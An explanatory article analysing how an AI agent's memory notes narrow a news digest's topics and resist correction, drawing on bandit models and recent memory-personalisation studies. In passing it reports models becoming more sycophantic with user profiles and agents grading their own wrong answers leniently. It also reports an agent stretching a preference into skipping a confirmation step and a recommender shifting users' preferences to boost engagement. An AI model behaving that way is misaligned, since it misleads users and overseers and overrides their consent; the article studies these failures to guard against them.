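A balanced start helps a lot. If the memory begins with ten kept items on each of the two topics, perhaps from back issues, housing's long-run share falls between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases.

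#### When only the top matches count

In the urn model, no topic disappears, because every item in memory keeps some influence. Most agents retrieve only a few matches from memory, so a topic can disappear. In the extreme case, the agent always follows the topic with the most kept items. If two topics start out tied, the first random choice decides which one the agent follows, and the other never returns.

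A less extreme agent might draw on ten kept items, five on each topic, with each new item replacing one of the ten at random. This is a crude model of retrieval, but it's easy to calculate. Eventually all ten items are on the same topic, and the agent cannot return to the other. This takes about 65 new items on average, or fewer than seven issues of a digest with only these two topics.

When an agent retrieves memories by similarity, using a single query for the whole issue, the most common kind of memory can fill all the results. The agent can reduce this risk by looking up memories separately for each candidate and judging the candidate by the share of matching items that the editor kept.

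### Where the assumptions fail

Both models treat topics as independent, a simplification that Jiang and colleagues also make in their recommender simulations. In a real digest, a story about homes near a new railway station is about both housing and transport, so after the agent has dropped transport, the editor's reaction to a housing story like this one can still provide evidence about that topic.

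This sort of overlap sometimes keeps a greedy agent from getting stuck, but apparently not often. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) analyses when a greedy algorithm succeeds if some options provide information about others. The algorithm can get stuck if there is a "decoy", meaning a false set of beliefs about the rewards in which an inferior option looks best and the predicted reward for that option is correct. Suppose the agent believes that housing is the editor's favourite topic, with 80% of items kept, when the editor would keep 90% of transport items. The agent continues to surface housing items and the editor continues to keep 80% of them, so nothing contradicts the belief.

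Slivkins and colleagues prove that the algorithm then has some chance, possibly very small, of staying with the decoy forever. Greedy choice can succeed when circumstances vary enough from one decision to the next and rewards follow a simple linear formula. But if the agent knows only that similar options have similar rewards, which is probably the most anyone could assume about news topics, greedy choice fails in almost all cases. Overlap between topics can also spread a mistake, for example when a few cuts of bus stories count against rail stories.

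Language models don't apply fixed thresholds either. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model simple bandit problems in which the model chose an arm 50 times. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40% of them and the two larger ones 65%. With twenty arms, the largest models tried only 45% and so learned nothing about the other eleven. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten choices and stayed with the best they had seen, much like the agent in the first model.

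The smallest model also behaved like an extreme version of the urn. When the researchers filled its history with repetitions of one action, it chose that action 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest model chose it only 14% of the time, but was still greedy. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable, so these percentages are out of date. Training the models on such problems made them explore more, though still not enough.

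An agent can do better on average and still lose a good option permanently. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) examined language models trained on bandit problems with 300 rounds. The trained models earned more than the untrained model but were more likely to abandon the best arm for the rest of a problem. In a given problem, they chose the best arm either almost always or hardly ever. A digest agent that behaved the same way would serve many editors very well but leave a few without a topic they wanted, and an average over all editors would hide this.

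A major news story can also bring a topic back. A national rail strike, for example, may be too important to leave out even if the notes file excludes its topic. In the first model, the agent always drops a topic when cuts are exactly one ahead, so one such story is enough to restore the topic if the editor keeps the story. "Permanent" is therefore too strong for topics that regularly produce major news. Quiet subjects such as fisheries are much less likely to return this way, because they may go for years without a story too important to omit.

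A written note is also harder to overturn than a count. If the editor keeps an item about a national strike, the agent can treat it as an exception and leave the note "The editor is not interested in transport" unchanged. That might be reasonable, since keeping the item doesn't show any interest in rural buses.

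## How much variety memory costs

The keep-or-drop rule and the urn are idealized, and a language model that reads a notes file may behave better or worse than either. The closest published measurements of this part of the loop come from two 2026 experiments, which tested how much variety language models lose when they answer with a user's preferences in memory. Neither used an editor's cuts, and because both kept the stored material fixed, they can't show whether the loss grows from run to run.

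### Ten answers to one question

Tan and colleagues started from real conversations between people and chatbots. A model extracted a lasting preference from each conversation, for example that a programmer likes to write cloud functions in Python. A second model checked that the person had expressed the preference and that the wording didn't overstate it. A third model was given the category (programming languages) but not the preferred option, and wrote a question about that category in a different situation, such as which language to teach in an introductory school class. Python is a good answer, but so are several other languages, and the user's preference for cloud functions doesn't determine which one to teach.

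The final set has 1,000 questions. Each comes with a history that mixes the original conversation with up to 50 unrelated ones from other people. Six models answered every question ten times without memory, ten times with the full history in context, and ten times with each of five memory systems.

The researchers left out conversations that were mainly about rewriting, translating or summarizing, because such requests usually express temporary requirements. They also left out preferences about style and format. Their results therefore apply to what an agent suggests rather than how it writes, and suggesting is closer to the digest agent's job of choosing stories.

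To measure variety, another model sorted each set of ten answers into kinds. Two answers are of the same kind if someone who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so a change of wording doesn't count. Its groupings matched those of two human annotators almost as well as the annotators' matched each other. *Distinct-k* is the number of kinds among k answers. *Class entropy* also reflects how evenly the answers are spread. If p_j is the share of answers of kind j, the entropy in bits is

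H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j.

The same formula works for the topics in an issue of the digest. Suppose ten items cover six topics, with 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 items each. The topic with three items contributes −0.3 × log₂ 0.3 = 0.52 bits, each topic with two contributes 0.46, and each topic with one contributes 0.33, for a total of 2.45 bits. An issue with seven items on one topic, two on another and one on a third has 1.16 bits. Ten items on ten topics would give 3.32 bits, and ten on a single topic would give zero.

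Averaged over all models and memory systems, class entropy was 34.1% lower with memory than without, and distinct-k was 25.0% lower. The change varied a lot between memory systems, and the table shows each system's average across the six models.

| What the model received | Class entropy | Distinct-k |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | +2.4% | +1.8% |
| MemoryOS: recent dialogue, older dialogue grouped by topic, and a long-term profile | −21.8% | −16.5% |
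| NaiveRAG: the past conversations most similar to the question, unedited | −22.8% | −17.1% |
| MemoryBank: past dialogue, summaries of events, and a portrait of the user | −39.6% | −28.6% |
| A-Mem: linked notes with generated descriptions | −39.9% | −28.7% |
| Mem0: short facts extracted from conversations | −46.7% | −33.9% |

Mem0's short facts look most like the sentences in the digest's notes file, and they cost the most variety.

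With memory, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same kind of answer all ten times to about 34% of the questions, compared with 6% without memory. In one case, a French-speaking user had told a chatbot how much the American jazz guitarist Pat Metheny meant to her. The test question asked for a musician to represent a country at a cultural diplomatic event. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna named the cellist Yo-Yo Ma seven times and three other musicians once each. With four of the five memory systems, it named Metheny all ten times, and with MemoryOS, nine times. In several of these answers, the model chose him to represent France.

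These percentages don't carry over directly to an agent that learns from cuts. Each preference in the test favours one option, so following it concentrates the answers on that option, whereas a cut usually produces a note to avoid something. If a digest covers twenty topics equally over a year, its topic entropy is 4.32 bits. Dropping transport lowers this only to 4.25 bits. Dropping five topics, the average loss under the keep-or-drop rule, lowers it to 3.91 bits, a fall of about 10%. Entropy is therefore a poor way to detect a missing topic. It changes much more after a note such as "the editor loves housing stories", which can lead the agent to fill half an issue with them.

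### Why notes narrow more than conversations

On average, the full history didn't narrow the answers, even though it contains the conversation in which the user stated the preference. Entropy was 34.7% lower with the memory systems than with the full history. This suggests that the narrowing occurs because memory systems pick out the preference and put it next to the question. In the full history, the same preference is a few lines in tens of thousands of tokens of other text.

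Memory systems perform two steps, extraction and retrieval, and the results help to separate their effects. NaiveRAG skips extraction. It retrieves similar conversations and passes them on unchanged, but variety still fell by 22.8%, so retrieval alone can cause much of the loss. Of the four systems that also extract or summarize, three lost considerably more variety but MemoryOS didn't, so extraction doesn't necessarily increase the loss. The systems also retrieved different numbers of entries, from three to ten, which makes it hard to say how much of the remaining difference is due to extraction.

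The explanation also fits some models better than others. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the full history reduced entropy from 1.37 to 1.03 bits, and NaiveRAG (1.04) and MemoryOS (1.12) reduced it no further. For GLM-5.3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the full history raised entropy. Giving a model the full history isn't necessarily a solution, either. A model that overlooks a preference among forty conversations keeps its variety, but it may also overlook the preference when the user wants it applied, which this test didn't measure.

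*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast between distilled notes and raw conversations in a different experiment. Over two weeks, 38 students at American colleges each asked a chatbot roughly 90 everyday questions. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as too agreeable if it didn't suggest that the person was at fault in any way.

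When the model had a memory profile distilled from the student's conversations, the rate of such replies rose by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. With the conversations themselves, it rose by 12, 2 and 4 points. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 points with the conversations but didn't change significantly with the profiles. GPT-5.1's rate didn't change significantly with either.

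Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize that came with the profiles may have mattered more than the information about the user. If so, the wording around a notes file deserves as much care as the notes. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that Ashia Wilson, one of the senior researchers, would bet that context affects much more than agreeableness. However, the experiment didn't test variety, so it shows only that a short profile can change a model's behaviour more than the conversations it was based on.

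*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason inside the models and the memory systems. Per token, the models gave more than twice as much attention (the weight a model places on each part of its input) to retrieved memories as to the user's question. The memory systems also returned entries when the question was unrelated to anything the user had said before. A system that always returns its five best matches will do so even if none of them are relevant. An agent could avoid this by returning nothing when no entry is similar enough.

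About half of the 1,700 test items in OP-Bench measure whether a model gives nearly the same reply to related but different questions. The score is one minus the average similarity of the replies. In the main comparison of four models, adding memory lowered this score by 12% to 43%. Of the memory systems tested, simple retrieval lowered it least for GPT-4o mini but most for the two Qwen models, so a builder can't rely on a ranking of memory systems from tests on a different model.

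#### Agents with few records

Tan and colleagues also varied how many unrelated conversations surrounded the one with the preference, using 200 of the questions and four memory systems. With no unrelated conversations, all four lost about the same amount, between 1.2 and 1.4 kinds of answer out of ten. With 100, the loss shrank to 0.9 for Mem0, 0.7 for MemoryBank, 0.5 for A-Mem and 0.4 for MemoryOS. MemoryOS already lost less than the other three with only five unrelated conversations.

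This is a problem for an agent with a single task. After a few months, the digest's notes file may hold twenty sentences, all about what the editor wants in the digest. It has no recipes or travel plans to dilute them, so every entry looks relevant to every issue. The digest is probably closer to the test with no unrelated conversations than to the one with a hundred. This is a conjecture, because a file with twenty preferences about different topics also differs from a history with only one preference.

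### Useful options that disappear

A fall in entropy shows that answers have become more alike, but the lost answers may have been bad. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a real loss by counting only options that would have been useful to the particular user.

They combined 50 user profiles with 100 open-ended requests for advice, such as a question about common kinds of side income. Each profile covered ten traits, including age, profession, health and a stated preference. For each question, the researchers pooled the options from answers written for all 50 users, which gave a list of about twenty. A model then marked which options on the list would be useful to each user. *Useful-item recall* is the share of these useful options that an answer contains:

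recall = (useful options in the answer) / (all useful options).

For one question with 13 options, for example, the model marked all 13 as useful to one user. Gemini 2.5 Flash's personalized answer for this user included three of them, a recall of 23%, while its general answer included six.

The framework, called PRISK, switches two parts of a personal assistant on and off separately. One is the profile, which is always in the model's context. The other is retrieved memory, up to three passages from earlier conversations that the system looks up when it judges them necessary. The researchers invented these conversations and made sure they were related to the question but didn't help answer it. The table shows recall for four of the 13 models and the average for all 13.

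| Model | Neither | Retrieved memory | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 66.4% | 34.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86.5% | 85.1% | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 46.4% | 40.1% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 54.4% | 37.0% | 22.1% |
| Average of 13 models | 81.3% | 55.0% | 43.5% | 39.6% |

The profile reduced recall more than retrieved memory did in all 13 models. For GPT-5.4, adding retrieved memory to the profile made almost no difference. The digest's notes file works like the profile, since the agent reads all of it before every issue. An agent that looked up notes for each candidate story might therefore lose less, though nobody has compared the two designs on a task like this.

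The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate statistical analysis of 200 combinations of user and question, Wang and colleagues estimated that the profile lowered recall by only 5.5 points and retrieved memory by 2.5. With both switched on, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 62.5% in their test of different retrieval depths, but 30.6% in the main results for what appears to be the same setting. The analyses consistently show that personalization lowers recall and that the profile matters more, but the estimated loss ranges from small to very large, so it would be unwise to plan around the figure of 40%.

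The missing options varied by user. On the question about side income, users aged 22 or under got suggestions such as online surveys and small digital tasks more often, and professional work less often. Women got crafts more often, and users in poor health got consulting less often. The case study covers only one question, with 42 options and many user traits, so chance probably explains some of the differences. Still, the results suggest that narrowing can begin without any feedback. If the digest's notes record that the editor works for a housing charity, the agent may start leaving out transport stories before the editor has cut any.

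### Attempts to restore variety

Both groups of researchers tried some remedies that users and builders could easily apply. Tan and colleagues first told the model to give each user a novel answer, which had little effect. Asking the question in ten different wordings worked better, but it raised variety both with and without memory, so the gap remained. They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it above the usual 1.0 added little variety for GLM-5.3 Flash, and the systems with memory still gave less varied answers than those without. GPT-6 Sol's answers tended to become slightly less varied when it reasoned for longer.

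Retrieving more entries reduced the loss of variety with NaiveRAG but not with Mem0. With NaiveRAG, going from one retrieved conversation to 20 cut the loss from 1.27 kinds of answer to 0.88. With Mem0, the loss was 1.13 with one entry, 1.35 with ten and 1.16 with 20. Mem0's extra facts about the user may add more preferences instead of diluting the dominant one, whereas NaiveRAG's extra conversations also add a lot of text about other things. This would fit the results, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

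Before answering, five models tested by Wang and colleagues considered whether they needed the profile and the retrieved memories. With both the profile and the memories switched on, this step recovered 5.5 to 14.2 points of useful-item recall. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, still far below the 86.5% it reached without any personal context.

The same step worked much better against irrelevant personal remarks, such as telling a retired police officer that GDP is like crime statistics. On a scale where 100 means no such remarks, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91.0. So an answer can stop mentioning the user and still be shaped by what the model knows about them. Checking the digest's drafts for odd references to the editor's tastes therefore won't reveal whether the notes have narrowed the selection. An operator has to compare the selection with one made without the notes.

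Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories between retrieval and answering. The methods that raised OP-Bench scores most, by up to 20%, often lowered performance on a separate test of how well the model used information about the user, by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved this ability raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. For a digest, losing some of this ability may be acceptable if the notes are mostly guesses, but less so if the editor wrote them.

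These remedies all leave the stored preferences unchanged and try to make the model use them more sparingly. None of the three groups tested the more direct approach of correcting a preference's scope. Storing "likes Python for cloud functions", with an instruction to ignore the preference for everything else, might have prevented much of the narrowing in the school-class question, and this would be simple to test.

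### When a narrower answer is the right one

A loss of variety isn't harmful if the user wants less variety. If an editor finds fisheries news tedious, an agent that learned to leave it out would produce a better digest with lower class entropy. But class entropy would also fall if the agent dropped something the editor would have kept, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

Tan and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they set each question in a different situation from the one in which the user stated the preference. They concede that people could still disagree about whether a preference applies, and say that settling this would require looking at the task and the user's intent, which they leave to other research. Their defence is convincing for the diplomatic event, since a user's love of Pat Metheny is no reason to send him to represent France. It's weaker for the school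 class, where Python is a sensible choice even without the user's preference.

A user who asks a question once sees only one answer and may not care that nine more would have been the same. This limits how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary chats. But a digest agent repeats its task about fifty times a year, so its editor sees the repeated answers.

Useful-item recall partly answers the objection, because it excludes options that wouldn't suit the user. But it still relies on a model to judge which options are useful. Six human annotators checked 34 of these judgements and on average agreed with the model 84% of the time, though they were judging for users they knew only from a profile.

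Wang and colleagues had annotators rate how useful the answers were, and the ratings fell much less than recall did. Without personal context, average recall was 81.3% and the mean rating was 4.6 out of 5. With profile and memory, recall fell by half to 39.6%, but the rating fell only to 4.3. The researchers accept that a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily make an answer less useful. They think fewer options may be fine in a highly personalized recommendation but harmful when someone needs a broad view before deciding. A digest meant to cover policy news is the second kind of case.

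The small fall in ratings may mean that the missing options had little value, or only that raters didn't know anything was missing. A person who reads a good answer with five options can't easily tell that it leaves out eight others. The digest's editor can't easily tell what was left out either, so the editor's satisfaction is weak evidence that the selection is broad enough.

The best evidence on what people want comes from users who judged answers to their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied recent questions and a profile from their own ChatGPT accounts, then compared pairs of answers, one written with their memories and one without. Their instructions didn't suggest that more personal answers were better. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of cases and the one without in 41.9%, and rated the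 rest about equal. When the model was told to bring in personal context wherever possible, 34.6% preferred memory and 49.3% preferred none. When it was told to use memories only where they would clearly improve the answer, slightly more preferred memory, 43.3% to 40.6%.

The researchers selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the figures don't describe everyday use. The researchers also didn't measure variety, and users may have disliked the personalized answers for other reasons, such as unwarranted assumptions about them. Preferences differed by model, with users preferring memory for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but clearly preferring no memory for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that people want more personal answers by default.

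Automatic judges chose answers with memory more often than users did. On the pairs where users had a strong preference, users chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with access to the same memories, chose it 67.2% of the time, and a model trained to predict human preferences chose it 81.1% of the time. An operator who uses a language model to judge whether the notes file has improved the digest may therefore get too favourable an assessment.

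How strongly the objection applies to the digest depends on where a note came from. If the editor wrote "no fisheries, please", leaving fisheries out follows the editor's instructions. If the agent inferred the note from one cut, the editor may not have that preference. Neither experiment covers that case, because Tan and colleagues discarded preferences that the conversation didn't support, and Wang and colleagues treated each profile as a correct description of the user. The models in these tests lost variety with accurate memories, and a misread preference would add errors of its own.

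## Keeping stored preferences open to correction

A misread preference does little harm if the agent drops it after a week or two. But some ways of maintaining memory cause *hardening*, in which a stored preference becomes harder to overturn the longer it stays, even with no new evidence that it is true.

### Nine copies of one mistake

CIPHER can reinforce a preference without new evidence because it stores the same preference again whenever an edit stays within the tolerance. Suppose the digest agent runs on CIPHER with k = 5. The editor cuts the bus item from issue 14, and the model infers "not interested in transport". The next eight issues have similar contexts, contain no transport stories and come back unedited. The agent now has nine entries for the same preference, all based on one deleted paragraph.

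At issue 23 the editor adds a story on rail fares by hand. This edit exceeds the tolerance, so the model infers that the editor wants transport news, and the agent stores this correction as a tenth entry. Before issue 24 it retrieves five entries. If they come from these ten, at least four repeat the mistake. If all ten contexts are equally similar to the new one and ties break at random, the agent has a 50% chance of missing the correction. Even with three corrections on file, corrections would outnumber mistaken entries among the five retrieved only about 5% of the time.

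A model merges the agent's stored entries. It might single out the one that differs from the rest or produce a compromise such as "limited interest in transport". But the entries have no dates or sources to show that the correction is the newest or that several of the others are copies.

All this follows from the algorithm, but no published experiment appears to have measured it. The rule made sense in Gao and colleagues' tests because silence from their simulated user did mean approval.

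The example also depends on the editor leaving eight issues unedited. If the editor still cuts two items a week, each edit exceeds the tolerance, and the model writes a new preference to explain that week's cuts, which probably won't mention transport. These new preferences dilute the false note instead of copying it. Under CIPHER, a note therefore becomes entrenched fastest when the editor has stopped editing.

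A stored preference can also grow broader as it becomes more fixed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, gives the example of a shopper who likes a fast checkout. Over many purchases, the agent may start to treat this preference as permission to skip the confirmation step.

### Similar loops in other agents

Experiments on other kinds of agent have measured parts of this process, though none of them used an editor's cuts.

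#### Agents that grade themselves

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* studies agents that grade their own answers and store both. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4 mini 54%. The researchers describe an "Echo Gap", in which wrong memories get too much credit and therefore more influence over later answers. This can happen even if the agent retrieves memories by similarity alone, because the model is shown the grades and relies more on memories with high ones.

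The researchers then had an agent write database queries for 1,534 questions, looking up four similar past attempts each time. About 42% of the memories it trusted were wrong. They calculated from the agent's error rate and its lenient grading that 28% would have been wrong without the feedback loop. Their model of the loop predicted 45%. Memory still raised accuracy slightly, from 52.4% to 54.0%. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when the agent stopped trusting memories that showed signs of error, such as a query that returned no data.

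Asking another model for a second opinion helped much less than checking against outside evidence. In the test with factual questions, the correlation between the stored scores and the truth rose from 0.22 to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded Claude Haiku's answers, and to 0.81 when the checker looked up external evidence. Asking a second model to review the digest's notes may also help little, because it would see the same deleted paragraph and might well find the same explanation plausible.

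An editor's cut is better feedback than the agent's own grade because the editor knows what they want. But when the agent leaves a topic out, the editor has nothing to judge. If the agent then treats an unedited issue as evidence that it was right to exclude the topic, it is effectively grading itself.

#### Agents that store their own lessons

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested whether agents should store general lessons at all. Their agents practised household tasks, shopping and science exercises in text-based simulations over ten rounds. The table shows average success on new tasks across three models and all three kinds of task.

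| What the agent kept | Success |
|---|---|
| Records of past attempts and their results | 53.5% |
| Rules inferred from those records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary guidance ("Anti-Persistence") | 59.9% |

With Anti-Persistence, the agent works out fresh guidance from its records when past results suggest that this will help, then discards it after the task. A more direct comparison varied only whether the agent kept the guidance. Discarding it raised success on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7% for Llama 4 Scout and from 92.7% to 96.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Both models also did better at shopping, by 12.3 and 6.7 percentage points respectively.

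The proposed explanation is "error reproduction". A mistaken rule influences what the agent does, the record of its actions goes into memory, and the agent infers the same rule from that record. Deleting the original rule therefore may not remove the error. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that discarding guidance helps. In most of the six settings examined, rules that descended from suspect rules were more likely to be suspect. But a rule counted as suspect if tasks that used it succeeded less often, and those tasks could simply have been harder.

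The digest's back issues could play the same role. Suppose the agent has left out transport stories for twenty weeks and then rereads those issues to learn the editor's taste. It will find no transport stories and might infer the exclusion again, even if someone has deleted the original note. An agent can guard against this by recording which notes shaped each issue.

The agents in these simulations learned after every task whether they had succeeded. The digest agent gets no result for a story it left out, so rereading the raw records would probably protect it less. With temporary guidance, the editor also has nothing to read or correct, and correct rules can be well worth keeping. In a separate test by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou with 30 tasks, supplying correct rules raised success from 23% to 40%, while wrong ones lowered it to 20%. A reasonable compromise for the digest is to keep the sentences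 the editor wrote and rebuild the inferred ones from the stored cuts before each issue.

#### Agents that get approval for bad answers

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated approval affects a memory. They gave nine models memories that mixed correct and misleading entries on subjects such as health, finance and privacy. A memory might include several stories about coffee relieving headaches but too little about the risks. Each model then answered three related questions in a row, and each answer went into its memory. In one version, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticized cautious advice.

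The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across the nine models.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user feedback | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions in the same round, because two of the three models tested without memory also did worse on the later questions. By round 3, biased feedback had added about ten percentage points. Without feedback, storing their own answers didn't make the models worse on average, which is mildly reassuring for an agent that only carries its notes over from week to week. An agent that records silence as approval may be closer to the second row, although the simulated user's active praise is a much stronger signal than an unedited draft. The test also measured unsafe advice, not missing topics.

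Xie and colleagues also gave the models a tool for correcting memories and a web search to check them. Without feedback, this cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe answers in round 3 from 55% to 14%. With biased feedback, the rate still rose from 19% in round 1 to 30% in round 3. The digest agent would have more trouble using such a tool, because a web search can't show whether an editor wants transport news.

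### Asking first and correcting afterwards

Even an accurate note can become wrong when a user's preferences change. An editor who did not want transport stories may want them once the government announces a new railway. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a framework designed at Meta for this kind of change. PAHF keeps short written notes on each user and works in three steps.

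1. *Ask before acting.* The agent looks up relevant notes. If the request is still ambiguous, it asks the user a question and stores the answer.
2. *Act.* The agent chooses an action based on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. *Correct after acting.* If the user objects to the result, a model decides whether the objection contains a preference worth storing. The agent then rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one if none is similar enough.

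In one example from PAHF, the agent has noted that Kate's favourite drink is Coke, and brings her one when she is sleepy. She says she prefers tea when she's sleepy, and the agent updates its notes. Later it brings her tea, but she says she now prefers coffee, and it updates them again. If Kate says nothing, the notes don't change, so a wrong note can persist, but it doesn't multiply as it can in CIPHER.

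#### Why the agent needs both kinds of feedback

Liang and colleagues analyse how many mistakes an agent makes over T rounds, where a mistake is any action that isn't the best one under the user's current preferences. The preferences change at most K times. A fraction γ of the rounds are ambiguous, meaning that even the best guess from what the agent knows has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. In an ambiguous round, the agent may ask up to k questions, each with m possible answers.

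Their first proposition deals with changing preferences when no round is ambiguous. Without corrections after acting, mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, because the agent cannot tell when a preference changed. In the proof, a user switches from one option to another at a random time, and an agent without corrections makes at least about T/4 mistakes on average, or 12.5 over 50 rounds. An agent that updates its notes after the first error following each change makes at most K mistakes, where K is the number of changes, so it makes at most one here.

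The second proposition covers ambiguity when preferences don't change. An agent that never asks makes mistakes in proportion to γT, the number of ambiguous rounds. Each well-chosen question cuts the chance of a wrong action by at least a factor of m, so after k questions that chance is at most m^−k and the expected number of mistakes is at most γTm^−k.

An agent that uses both kinds of feedback makes an expected number of mistakes of at most the order of

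O(K + γTm^−k).

The first term covers changes in preference, and the second covers the ambiguity that remains after the questions. Suppose there are 50 rounds and two changes of preference, 40% of the rounds are ambiguous, and the agent may ask one question with four possible answers. The upper bound is then 2 + 20/4 = 7 mistakes on average. A second question lowers the bound to 3.25.

#### Results with simulated users

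The experiments used GPT-4o as the agent in two simulated settings. In one, a robot fetched or put away objects for 40 users. In the other, a shopping assistant chose one of three products, or none, for 20 users. The agent learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and gave it a second test. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agent completed correctly.

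| Agent | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Accepts corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the robot setting, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Once it had confidently recorded preferences, it no longer noticed any ambiguity, so it rarely asked. It did better in the shopping setting but stayed well behind the agents that accepted corrections. For an agent that already accepted corrections, also asking questions added only 0.5 percentage points after the change in the robot setting and 3.4 in shopping.

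These results show that corrections can repair outdated notes quickly, at least with simulated users. They are weaker evidence about gradual drift, because the researchers changed each user's preferences all at once and, in the robot setting, mostly reversed them.

### Mistakes the editor can't see

The limit of K mistakes depends on the user's feedback revealing the right action whenever the agent gets something wrong. Feedback on a digest often doesn't do this, because an editor can't object when the digest leaves out a story they've never heard of, whereas Kate can see the Coke and object to it.

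Suppose the editor becomes interested in transport again at issue 30. The editor sees no mistake to correct, and the agent doesn't ask because its note about transport is unambiguous. The agent can keep omitting stories the editor wants for as long as the digest runs. This is the bad case in the first proposition, where the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of issues.

PAHF's guarantee is much more relevant to likes that are out of date, because the editor can still cut the unwanted stories. But a cut without an explanation gives the agent less information than the correction the proof assumes.

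The agent might also infer from other information that a note is outdated. If the editor mentions a new job at a rail passengers' group, the exclusion of transport probably no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 400 scenarios in which new evidence made an old memory invalid. Models often accepted outdated assumptions when the user's question contained them. They also struggled to recognize when a change in one part of a user's life should invalidate related memories, so an operator shouldn't rely on the model alone to spot outdated exclusions.

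### Natural and induced drift

The railway announcement causes natural drift. If the editor instead loses interest in transport because the digest leaves it out, the drift is induced, and the agent's initially mistaken note becomes true.

Carroll and colleagues simulated how this could happen in a recommender system. Their simulated users shift their preferences towards content they expect to see, because those preferences are easier to satisfy. The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which optimizes for immediate engagement, with one trained to maximize engagement over time. They also trained a version of the long-term recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their original preferences or from the way those preferences would naturally drift.

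The table shows how well the recommended items suited users' final preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. Higher scores are better.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | After random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
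| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scores best by users' current preferences and worst by the other two standards. Carroll and colleagues measure induced drift as the difference between the first and last columns. The difference is 8.58 for this recommender, 3.70 for the myopic one and 0.71 for the one with the penalty.

A digest agent that only tries to avoid next week's cuts is most like the myopic recommender, which still changed users' preferences, though less. Counting edits corresponds to the first column of the table, so it can't reveal such a change.

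The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often. The researchers made some preferences easier to satisfy than others, so that a recommender could gain by shifting users towards them. In 2022 they noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice, though they cited earlier studies in which the content people saw affected their preferences.

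The evidence from human editing is suggestive but indirect. Gieber's wire editors and the writers studied by Baumler and colleagues largely accepted what they were given to edit, but this doesn't show that their tastes changed lastingly.

An editor's reaction to a single story can't show which of these explanations is right either. Suppose the agent includes a transport story after a year without any, and the editor cuts it. The original note may have been right, the editor's interest may have faded naturally, or the digest may have caused it to fade. Back issues the editor made by hand may show that the original note was wrong, but not whether a later loss of interest was natural.

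### Rules for maintaining the notes

The following rules address these problems. Researchers have tested parts of some of them, but apparently never all of them together or with an editor who only cuts.

1. *Give every entry a date and a source.* The source should be either the editor's own words or the edit that led to the entry. *HabitusMem* stores each claim about a user with its evidence and scope, and marks it as active, superseded or retracted. A preference for rail stories might supersede one for bus stories, for example, whereas an editor might retract a true fact about their employer because they don't want the agent to use it. *HabitusMem* did better than other memory systems on two benchmarks. But the researchers attribute its better answers mainly to training it to select what each request needs, so the overall scores don't show how much the labels help.

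2. *Record silence separately from approval.* An entry could state that since issue 14 the agent has shown no transport stories, so the editor has neither kept nor cut any. In the CIPHER example, the agent would then have one exclusion based on one cut, instead of nine matching entries. The results from *MemEvoBench* support this rule only indirectly, since they show that false approval does harm but not that an agent benefits from labelling silence.

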